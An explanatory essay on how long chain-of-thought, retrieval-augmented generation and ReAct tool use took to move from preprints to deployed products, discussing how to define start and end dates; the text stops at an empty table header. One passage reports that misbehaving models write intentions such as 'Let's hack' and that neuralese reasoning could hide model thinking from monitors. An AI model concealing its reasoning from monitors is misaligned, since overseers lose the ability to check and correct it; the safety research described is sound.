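# How long machine-learning ideas take to get from preprint to deployed systems: chain-of-thought, retrieval and tool use

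## The three methods and the question of how long adoption takes

The adoption lag of a machine-learning method is the time between the first public paper on the method and its routine use in deployed AI systems. Three methods have histories detailed enough to measure it. Chain-of-thought makes a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. Tool use interleaved with reasoning, best known from the 2022 paper ReAct, has the model alternate between writing down a thought and calling outside software such as a search engine. All three were named in research papers between 2020 and 2022 and are now ordinary parts of commercial AI products. How long did each take to get from paper to routine use, and do those times help predict when the next method will reach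 routine use?

### Models, prompts and the software around them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software adds the predicted token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training sets the model's parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its predictions. Most of training consists of predicting the next token in huge collections of text, which *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) describes as capturing the statistical regularities of that text. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model has no record of later events.

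A prompt is the text a model receives when somebody uses it, including the question and any accompanying instructions, worked examples or documents. A new prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and anybody with access to the model can try one in a minute. Training a large model is slow and expensive, and few organisations can do it.

Hardly anyone uses a model without other software around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the layout of the network), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs. A scaffold is the ordinary software in such a system that builds the model's prompts, fetches documents for it or runs its tool calls. A scaffold can be very simple. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for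 Security and Emerging Technology, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) count even the step that rewrites a user's question into a better prompt as a separate component, because it happens outside the model's training. A frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time together with the software through which people use it.

A preprint is a paper that researchers post publicly, usually on the arXiv server, before or without peer review. In machine learning, the public often first learns of a method from a preprint.

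### One question, four answers

One question that is easy to get wrong is how many full years passed between the launches of Apollo 17 and Artemis II. Apollo 17 launched in December 1972, and Artemis II, the next flight to take people to the Moon, launched on April 1, 2026. The answer is 53. Subtracting 1972 from 2026 gives 54, which is one too many because Artemis II launched before the December anniversary.

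Suppose a model's training text ends in 2023, and the newest article in it gives November 2024 as the planned launch date for Artemis II. Asked for only a number, the model might answer 52. The launch date is wrong, and subtracting 1972 from 2024 ignores the months. (A current model would probably manage this subtraction without help, but the example separates the two kinds of mistake.) Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls this a snap answer, because the question goes through the network once and a response comes out. Snap answers can be pretty good, but a single pass allows only a limited amount of computation, usually too little for complicated mathematics or programming.

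**Chain-of-thought** gets around that limit by having the model write out its steps. The same model might then generate: "Apollo 17 launched in December 1972. Artemis II launched in November 2024. December 2023 makes 51 years, and the next anniversary had not arrived. The answer is 51." The arithmetic is now right, but the answer is further from the truth than the snap answer was, because the model has the wrong date for Artemis II and writing out steps adds no facts.

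Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, the steps and the answer, and the model then answered a new question in the same way. In their opening example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, but reached the correct answer, 9, when they included the steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9). Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got large gains without worked examples by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

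Writing out steps can help a model because each new token depends on all the text before it, so a written result is available to every later pass. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the text to working memory. They point out that in the transformer, the architecture under nearly all frontier systems, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through this text. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through it. By September 2026, *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) could describe writing ideas down in English, in a "scratchpad", as what existing frontier models do.

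**Retrieval-augmented generation** supplies the missing fact. Before the model sees the question, a search component called a retriever picks the passages that seem most relevant from a collection of documents, and the scaffold adds them to the prompt. For the Moon question, it might find a passage in the Space.com article *Splashdown! Artemis 2 astronauts return to Earth after historic NASA mission* reporting that Artemis II launched on April 1 and took people back to the Moon for the first time since Apollo 17 in December 1972. That passage omits the year of the Artemis II launch, but a second document, such as Drake (2026), *NASA’s Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*, would provide the full date, April 1, 2026. With both texts in the prompt, the model has the right dates, but if it still has to answer at once, it may well subtract 1972 from 2026 and produce 54.

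The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who started from the complaint that language models cannot easily expand or revise what they have stored in their parameters. Their retriever turns every passage *z* into a list of numbers **d**(*z*) and the question *x* into a list **q**(*x*) of the same length. It then ranks the passages by the inner product of the two lists, which is large when passage and question point in the same direction:

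*p*(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( **d**(*z*)ᵀ **q**(*x*) )

The top few passages go to the generator, the model that writes the answer, and the program simply concatenates the passage and the question. When facts change, new documents can take the place of new training. Lewis and colleagues replaced a 2016 copy of Wikipedia with a 2018 copy, and accuracy on who held office in 2018 rose from 4% to 68% without any change to the model. They also trained parts of the retriever and the generator together. In many later systems, as Schiestle and Imbrie describe them, the retrieved text is just added to the prompt of an existing model.

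**ReAct** joins the written steps to the fetching. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set up a loop with three parts. The model writes a thought, then an action in a fixed format; the scaffold carries out the action and pastes the result, called an observation, into the prompt; the model reads the longer prompt and writes its next thought. In their question-answering set-up there were only three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" found the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer. On the Moon question the loop could run like this:

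| Thought (from the model) | Action (from the model) | Observation (from the scaffold) |
|---|---|---|
| I need both launch dates, then the number of full years between them. | search[Apollo 17] | Apollo 17 launched in December 1972. |
| Next I need the date for Artemis II. | search[Artemis II] | Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026. |
| December 2025 makes 53 years. The next anniversary comes after the launch. | finish[53] | (the loop ends) |

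Yao and colleagues also state the idea formally, expanding the agent's set of actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything the agent could write in language. An action from *A* affects the outside world and returns an observation, while a thought from *L* only adds to the context the model uses to choose its next step.

This question does not need the loop, since one round of retrieval followed by written steps would also reach 53. The loop is useful when the second search depends on what the first one found. One of the worked examples in the ReAct prompts asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. Looking up the orogeny shows that the next search should be for the High Plains. That search returns an ambiguous page, so another is needed for the High Plains in the United States. A retriever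 working from the original question alone could not be counted on to find that page. Searching without written reasoning can also fail. Yao and colleagues show a question about a hotel whose size had changed since the test's answer was recorded. The version that searched without writing thoughts failed, while ReAct found the current figure.

Products now use the same loop with many more tools. In an example from BlueDot's *What is AI scaffolding*, a user asks what to pack for a trip, and the model calls a function that returns current weather data. A company can also connect a model to its order database or a scheduling system that books meetings.

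### Who wants to know

Adoption lags matter to software developers who build products on a model. They have to decide which methods to put into the scaffold, the software around the model, and that work may lose its value if the next model does the same thing unaided. A developer who knew whether that was one year away or five would spend the time differently. Schiestle and Imbrie call it system-to-model innovation when a technique starts out in the scaffold and a later model learns the behaviour in training. Chain-of-thought is one of their main examples. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make its o1 model reason step by step by default, which made the handwritten prompt that used to produce such reasoning unnecessary.

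Schiestle and Imbrie suggest that research communities building new systems around today's models could provide early signs of what frontier models will do later, so they want governments to watch these communities. They discuss OneGen, a design from researchers with Ant Group that combines RAG's retriever and generator in a single model. In July 2025 they saw no evidence yet of widespread adoption, but they thought such designs could spread quickly because many well-known products already rely on retrieval. Whether that was a reasonable expectation depends on how fast earlier methods spread from a similar position and how many never spread.

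How long adoption takes has become an urgent question for safety researchers, who want time to prepare. If a model reasons in readable English, a person or a second program can check the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, note that misbehaving models often write down their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack". They also warned in 2025 that this could stop. Researchers had already published designs for reasoning in "neuralese", in which the intermediate steps are internal vectors, long lists of numbers that are never turned into words. A monitor that reads text could read little or none of this reasoning. In September 2026, little more than a year after the warning, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture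 that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Anyone who had expected such architectures to take five years to get from preprint to frontier system would have planned to have monitoring tools ready far too late.

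The lag for a single method can be months or years, depending on what counts as adoption. Wei and colleagues posted their chain-of-thought paper in January 2022. In May, Kojima and colleagues showed that adding one sentence to a prompt was enough to trigger the method. Anybody with access to a suitable model could then use it, which makes the lag four months. That figure is generous, because a trick that works for people who know it is not yet a product. If adoption instead means that several companies had trained the behaviour into their models, the lag is just under three years. By Schiestle and Imbrie's account, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all announced reasoning models in November and December 2024, after OpenAI's o1. Adoption could also reasonably be dated to the first public product that uses the idea, a documented feature for developers, default use in a leading system, or use by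 at least half of some stated population.

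## What counts as the start and the end of an adoption lag

An adoption lag is a subtraction:

*lag* = *end date* − *start date*

The four-month and nearly three-year lags for chain-of-thought both start from the January 2022 preprint, so they differ only in their end dates. The start date can also vary.

Multitouch, which lets a screen follow several fingers at once, took 22 years to get from publication in 1985 to a product, according to Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*. They mention it together with the computer mouse, which William English and Doug Engelbart built in 1965 and which became popular only in the 1990s. The two lags aren't comparable, because the first runs from a paper to a product and the second from a working device to popularity. They therefore don't show that such ideas generally take two or three decades. Counted from its first publication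 to its first sale, the mouse would have a shorter lag.

### Where the clock starts

The earliest possible start is the first precursor, meaning the first work that contains some part of the idea, but there is nearly always an earlier one. For example, Cao and colleagues reproduce part of the reference list of an Apple touch-screen patent, which includes a 1984 master's thesis on a multiple-touch input device, a year older than the paper they count from. Readers also can't tell which of this week's preprints will turn out to be precursors of something important, so lags measured from precursors are of little use for forecasting.

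The first preprint is the earliest public paper that describes the whole method. Preprint servers record the date, so two people who agree on what the method is should find the same one. That date is also roughly when outsiders could first have copied the idea.

The preprint that named an idea is easier to find than the first to describe it, because later papers cite it. Sometimes the two are the same. If someone else had already described the same procedure under another name, counting from the naming preprint makes the lag look shorter than it was.

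First private use inside a company would be the best start for measuring how long the engineering takes, but outsiders seldom learn the date. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions that GPT-4 came out only after six months in which OpenAI, by its own account, studied the model's risks and refined it. Any method already in the model when those six months began had half a year of private use before the public could try it. In the same paper's interviews, 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether AI companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected the companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public deployment. This is a small group's guess, but if the half who expected internal use are right, the delay between private and public use will grow.

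For most purposes, the first preprint is the best start point for an adoption lag. Its date is public, and a forecaster can begin measuring the lag on the day it appears.

### Four places to stop it

The end points need tests that two people would apply in the same way. These are strict enough for that:

| End point | Test | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| First product | Anyone in at least one country can sign up for the product or buy it, and its maker has documented that it uses the idea. | A research demo, code on its own, or a trial for invited users |
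| Developer feature | A major provider's official documentation describes the idea as something developers can switch on or call, and any paying customer can do so. | Advice on writing prompts, or another company's add-on |
| Default | In a new account with unchanged settings, a leading system uses the idea on most of a fixed set of questions where it would help. None of the questions asks for it. | A mode that the user has to select |
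| Common use | A dated count or representative sample shows that at least half of a stated population uses the idea. | Companies that say they plan to use it |

"Major" and "leading" are still open to argument. The simplest remedy is to list the providers and systems, for example the top five in a public ranking at the time, before looking up any dates.

The rule about advice matters most for chain-of-thought. If a provider's guide recommends adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, the developer still has to add the phrase, and the provider supports nothing new.

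Whether a technique is in common use depends heavily on the population measured. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers, and ten of them send 90% of all requests. If those ten use retrieval for every request and nobody else uses it, retrieval is in 90% of requests but 1% of customers use it. Both figures are correct, but either one is close to useless unless the report says whether it counts requests or customers.

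The four end points need not come in this order. A company can train a behaviour into its own chatbot and make it the default before any provider offers it to developers.

### When the deployed version differs from the paper's

Products seldom use a paper's method unchanged. Many later RAG systems, for example, leave out the joint training that Lewis and colleagues used. These systems all count as adoptions if "RAG" only means adding retrieved text to the prompt. If the term also requires joint training, they don't count, and the lag to common use may not have ended yet.

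The broad definition seems better here, since the new facts come from the fetched text. But it also applies to papers, so any earlier research system that looked up documents and fed them to a model would count as RAG too, and the start date might have to move back. Using the narrow definition for papers and the broad one for products makes the lag too short.

An idea has to be defined before its adoption can be dated. ReAct could be defined as a loop of written reasoning, tool call and result, repeated as needed. Under that definition, a product that replaces the paper's text commands with structured function calls would still count as adopting ReAct, but one that always runs a single search before the model starts would not.

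Chain-of-thought is a harder case because a model can write out its reasoning in response to a prompt or because it was trained to. These count as the same idea only if chain-of-thought is defined by the written steps rather than by the prompt. It makes sense to record two labelled lags, one for the prompting method and one for the trained behaviour.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their data, which count citations to individual papers even though several papers can be about one idea. If an inventor cites only the third paper on an idea, the lag for that paper is shorter than the lag for the idea.

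Even a careful definition leaves some room for judgement, and the amount can be checked. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) had a language model judge whether the abstracts of thousands of papers drew conclusions about particular models or about AI in general. To check these judgements, the two researchers independently coded a sample, and a language model settled their disagreements by applying the written rules. The same could be done for adoption. If two people using the same definition can't agree on whether a product uses an idea, that lag isn't yet reliable enough to include in an average.

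### Products that come before the paper

If the lag is counted from the first preprint, it is zero when a company posts its paper on the day it launches the product, and negative when the paper comes later. For example, if engineers start using a method privately, put it into a product four months later, and publish the paper ten months after they started, the lag is 4 − 10 = −6 months.

Secrecy can make adoption look faster. If a company delays publishing a paper by six months, the measured lag from preprint to deployment falls by six months, even though its engineers worked no faster.

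In April 2025 the *Financial Times* described delays of this kind at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the aim was to protect the company's edge. The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to a summary of the story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely. An embargo makes negative lags possible, but it doesn't show that any particular method reached users before its paper did.

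OpenAI and much of the industry kept their training procedures secret from GPT-3 onwards, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which also reports the observation that this secrecy began when models became worth money. DeepMind became secretive later. GPT-3 came out in 2020, the same year as the paper that named RAG, so none of the three methods spread in a fully open industry.

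Later, less direct evidence points the same way. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI developers on what they disclose, and its average score fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited by Gringras and Salahshoor. The transparency scores cover far more than research methods. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), an analysis of 11 years of papers from five leading AI conferences, suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to applications. This guess about motives is plausible, but a study of published papers can't show how many others companies withheld.

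A method that a company never publishes has no start date and drops out of the data. If another group later publishes the same idea, that group's preprint will look like the start. The missing methods probably make the average lag look longer, the opposite of what embargoes do. Products can use work close to application soonest, so a data set without it contains too many slow ideas. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

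### What each record can date

Model reports describe how developers built a model, so they are the natural place to look for the methods it uses, but they often come out late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety testing, and that OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research weeks after the product. Dating adoption by that card would make the lag look too long by at least those weeks.

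Reports are also selective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues methods used in open models. It acknowledges that it omits methods closed companies developed for themselves and everything after pre-training, the initial text-prediction phase. A catalogue limited to pre-training would miss the reinforcement learning that made o1 reason by default, as well as retrieval and tool use wherever the scaffold handles them. Developers also tend to cite their own organisation's work, and 5 of the 17 innovations the paper lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. How old a model's components were when it used them is a separate measure, called component age.

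Product announcements are better for dating the first product, since they usually give an exact date. But a company can advertise a "research assistant" without explaining how it works, or announce a feature long before most people can use it. The first product's date is therefore the day the public could sign up.

Code repositories seem closer to practice than papers are. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) followed 1,747 papers published between 2015 and 2022 on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability in AI. On average, the papers took about one year to reach a repository and more than eight years to reach a patent.

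A paper "reached a repository", ending the measured lag, when code linked to it got its first star (a bookmark) or fork (a copy) on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The code may be the authors' own, and one reader's click is enough. This shows that somebody noticed the code, but it falls far short of a first product. About half of the papers, 860, got that far. Papers whose authors share no code can't be measured this way. Of the conference papers studied in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, 27% used open datasets but came without code.

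The eight-year figure needs even more caution. The papers date from 2015 at the earliest and the patent data end in 2022, so no observed lag could be longer than about eight years. Septiandri and colleagues used a survival estimate, which treats papers without a patent citation as censored, meaning that they could still be cited after the data end. Only 97 of the 1,747 papers had been cited in a patent, so the typical paper had not reached a patent by then, and its eventual lag, if it ever has one, is unknown. The sample may also make the field look slightly better than it is, because Septiandri and colleagues removed papers with fewer citations than years since publication.

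Cao and colleagues used a much longer record, with 23,432 papers from four leading conferences on human-computer interaction between 1980 and 2018 and about 70,000 citations to them in US patents. The average lag was 10.5 years when they worked back from each patent to the papers it cites, and 7.5 years when they worked forward from each paper to the first patent that cites it.

The forward and backward lags are different quantities. If one patent cites a paper after 5 years and another cites it after 20, the forward lag is 5 years, but the backward average includes both citations. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to young papers, since a paper from 2012 could have a lag of at most six years by 2018. When they kept only papers from before 2000, the forward average rose to 10.4 years.

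They also found that the backward lag grew from around 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014, and concluded that research and practice may not be efficiently connected. Part of that growth comes from the data, which includes only papers from 1980 onward, so a 1989 patent could not cite anything in it more than nine years old. Still, they point to a similar rise across science as a whole, from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018, so the trend may be real even if its size is doubtful.

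The backward measure gave a lag of 17 years for general AI conferences, 13 for natural language processing and 10 for computer vision. A patent citation is a legal record of earlier work, and inventors may cite an old paper long after products have taken up its idea, so the 13-year lag does not mean that RAG would reach products only in 2033. In 2018, the lag was below 6.3 years for inventors who cited their own research and more than 14.6 for everyone else. That comparison may be more relevant to AI companies that both publish papers and build products.

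Cao and colleagues define the patent lag as ending on the date the patent was issued, but elsewhere describe it as ending on the filing date. Septiandri and colleagues put the usual time between filing and grant at 24 to 30 months, so the choice of end date can change the measured lag by two years or more.

Cao and colleagues note that many patents never lead to a product, and that startups often launch software without a patent. Even when both exist, the patent can come after the product. In August 2012, the patent office issued the Apple patent that lists the 1984 thesis among its references, about five years after multitouch became a product by Cao and colleagues' count.

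Surveys and usage logs are the obvious ways to measure common use. A survey can cover customers of many companies, but respondents may not know what they are using. Someone whose chatbot searches the web by default might answer "no" when asked about retrieval-augmented generation. Logs avoid this problem because the server records each search. However, a log covers only one provider, which decides whether to publish the numbers, and requests are easier to count than users.

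### Two other lags that are easy to confuse with adoption

Newspapers and researchers often report how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The size of the gap depends on which tests are used. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

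This lag starts when a closed model reaches a given test score and ends when an open model matches it. The open model may have used a different method, so a four-month gap doesn't mean that a newly published method takes four months to reach open models.

The other lag runs from a company's release of a model to the publication of academic papers that test it. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, found that across 1,845 publications comparing language models, the newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. For preprints the median was 218 days. Slow journals explain only part of this, because in the articles with usable records the model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) uses almost the same measure for medicine and calls it the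 "evaluation lag".

Gringras and Salahshoor measure the lag in capability instead of days. In their data, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index, and the gap grew by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. Academic papers clearly trail the frontier, but the size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests were run, and fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave that date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

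Academic evaluations are a poor record of adoption. In the first quarter of 2026, the model that papers most often took as their main subject was still GPT-4o, from May 2024. Among papers with full text, only 5.6% of those that tested models able to use tools disclosed tool use, and 21.2% of those that tested reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. A search of this literature for when reasoning or tool use became the default would mostly find older models, with the relevant settings unreported.

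## Chain-of-thought: from a way of prompting to a way of training

Chain-of-thought got its name in January 2022, but researchers had already been training neural networks to write out their working for almost five years. The start date for measuring its adoption lag therefore depends on what counts as the idea. The end date does too, because the prompting method that Wei and colleagues described and the training behind today's reasoning models produce similar-looking text in different ways.

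### Written steps before 2022

Wei and colleagues credit Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) with pioneering the use of plain-language steps for word problems. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling's group built a dataset of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions. They trained a small network to write the solution before picking an answer. It got 36.4% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

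Standard text-generating networks trained on the same written solutions scored just over 20%, so writing out steps wasn't enough alone, at least for networks of that size. The network that did better could also carry out exact operations, such as multiplication and division, while it wrote. But most of the problems it solved took only one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes are needed for 120 slices if each cake gives 10.

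Four years later, language models were big enough for writing out the steps to make a clear difference to accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each, with solutions written by people. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 (trained the existing models further) on these examples. A 6-billion-parameter version solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write the full solution, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

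Cobbe and colleagues also had the model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the best one. For the verifier's training, they labeled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. The same criterion was later used in training reasoning models.

They also extrapolated from their fine-tuning results without the verifier, estimating that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. They called the extrapolation naive, and it proved a poor guide because the method changed.

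Both of these groups changed the parameters of their networks. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues did too in *Show Your Work* (2021), but they also tried putting the steps in a prompt. They called the written working a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, before writing 86. On a polynomial evaluation test, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% right when its prompt held four examples with answers alone, and 20.1% when the examples included the working. A model with 8 billion parameters got 31.8% right after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 50.7% after fine-tuning on examples with working.

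Prompts containing worked steps are slightly older than the paper that named chain-of-thought, but it is still reasonable to measure the lag from that paper, by Wei and colleagues. The earlier scratchpads followed a fixed procedure that somebody had to design for each task, while Wei and colleagues used ordinary sentences, which suit nearly any question that people can talk through. Starting from the scratchpad paper would add only about two months to any lag.

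### The 2022 prompting papers

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand, without tuning them, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. They compared this with a standard prompt whose examples gave only answers, in models of very different sizes. On GSM8K the percentages of correct answers included these:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
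|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues reported that the method began to help at around 100 billion parameters, although in their own figures it had already tripled the accuracy of Google's PaLM at 62 billion. It helped little or not at all on easy problems. On questions that need a single operation, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

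These figures come from a revised version that cites work from as late as May 2022, so not all of them were public in January. The start date depends on the method, which was public then.

With eight examples and no training on the task, the largest PaLM model narrowly beat the 55% that GPT-3 had reached with fine-tuning and a verifier. Kojima and colleagues list a score of 74.4% for the same PaLM model when it generated many chains of thought and the most common answer was taken. That is close to 80%, a score that Cobbe and colleagues had projected would require 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as PaLM had.

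Wei and colleagues tested why the steps help, using the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model on GSM8K. The model scored 14.3% with the steps and 6.5% with the standard prompt. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, so extra computation before the answer doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the steps came after the answer, the score was 6.1%, which suggests that the model uses the steps it has written, and that the worked examples do more than remind it of relevant facts. Writing only an equation didn't help either (5.4%), probably because these problems are hard to turn into an equation in one go.

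Kojima and colleagues then removed the worked examples. They ran each question through the model twice. The first prompt ended in "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning. The second contained the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number as the final answer. With a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Prompts with eight worked examples that showed the steps still did better, at 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on common-sense questions.

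They ran these tests in April and May 2022 through OpenAI's commercial service, so any other customer who knew the phrase could have done the same.

### From asking for steps to rewarding answers

Training can make a model write out its reasoning steps without users having to repeat a prompt every time. Wei and colleagues pointed out that getting people to write these steps for a whole training set could be too expensive, and suggested that synthetic data, written by a model, might avoid the expense.

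Another group had already tried it. In March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought preprint, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published a way for a model to produce its own training examples. The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", and the basic loop is simple:

1. Give the model a prompt with a few worked examples, and have it write steps and an answer for every problem in a training set.
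2. Keep the solutions that end in the correct answer and throw away the rest.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the solutions that remain.
4. Have the new model write a fresh batch of solutions, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

The training set only needs questions and correct answers. People have to write out the steps for the first few examples, but nobody has to write or check the rest.

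Zelikman and colleagues showed that this loop approximates reinforcement learning. Let *x* be a question, *y* its correct answer, *r̂* the steps the model writes and *ŷ* the answer it ends with. The reward 1(*ŷ* = *y*) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training aims to raise the expected total reward *J*, and the direction in which to change the parameters is

∇*J* = Σ E[ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) · ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*, *r̂* | *x*) ]

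where the sum runs over the questions and E is the average over the solutions the model might write. The last factor, ∇ log *p*, is the change that would make one particular solution more likely. Multiplying it by the reward keeps this change for correct solutions and cancels it for wrong ones.

Suppose a model tries the earlier cafeteria problem (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought) four times, and two attempts end in the correct answer, 9, while the others end in 27 and 3. A person using a prompt would get one of these answers without knowing whether it was right. The formula makes the full text of the two correct attempts more likely next time and does not use the other two. Many later methods also subtract the average reward, here 0.5, so that each correct attempt counts +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5, which makes wrong solutions less likely as well.

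Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Putting worked steps in the prompt barely changed its score on GSM8K (3.1%, against 3.0% without them). Fine-tuning on answers alone raised the score to 5.8%, and STaR raised it to 10.7%. These scores are poor, but they show that training could make steps useful to a model too small to benefit from them in the prompt. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, STaR reached 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 30 times larger.

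A model in this loop learns nothing from problems it never solves. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, having it write steps that lead there, and deleting the hint before training. They could not get the loop started with GPT-2, an older and weaker model.

Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. On a question with five options, a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time, and the loop then trains it on whatever reasoning it wrote. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to get more varied solutions, more of those solutions reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

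The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 used reinforcement learning of this general kind on a far larger scale. The clearest published case is the January 2025 report on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from an existing model and rewarded only correct final answers and a required format, without first showing it any worked solutions. Its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. While a prompt can supply examples of how to reason, this kind of training reinforces any text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person would have written it.

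### When products picked it up

The first sign of adoption came unannounced, before any of these reasoning models. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* that adding "Let's think step by step" no longer helped it on arithmetic. ChatGPT usually did best on those problems with no instruction, and it could write out the steps without being told to. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained it on similar problems with step-by-step solutions. The phrase still helped on some other kinds of reasoning.

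If so, chain-of-thought became the default for arithmetic within 14 months of the preprint, and within 10 if ChatGPT behaved this way from the start. This default covers only some questions. It also doesn't count as a first product, because the maker must document that the product uses the idea, and the evidence here comes from outside testers.

OpenAI's o1-preview does count. It came out on September 12, 2024, according to Epoch AI's table of release dates, and OpenAI documented its use of chain-of-thought at launch. Paying ChatGPT customers could use it that day. But OpenAI at first limited developer access to its highest usage tier, which did not meet the requirement that any paying customer can use the feature. DeepSeek-R1 came out on January 20, 2025, with documented access for any customer, so developer access met the requirement by then at the latest.

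In both cases users had to select the reasoning model. GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, is the clearest candidate for the point at which reasoning became the default. OpenAI added a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons first. It is uncertain whether the router chose the slower model for most of the questions where reasoning would have helped, so August 2025 is an early estimate.

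| Event | Date | End point | Months after Wei and colleagues | Months after STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
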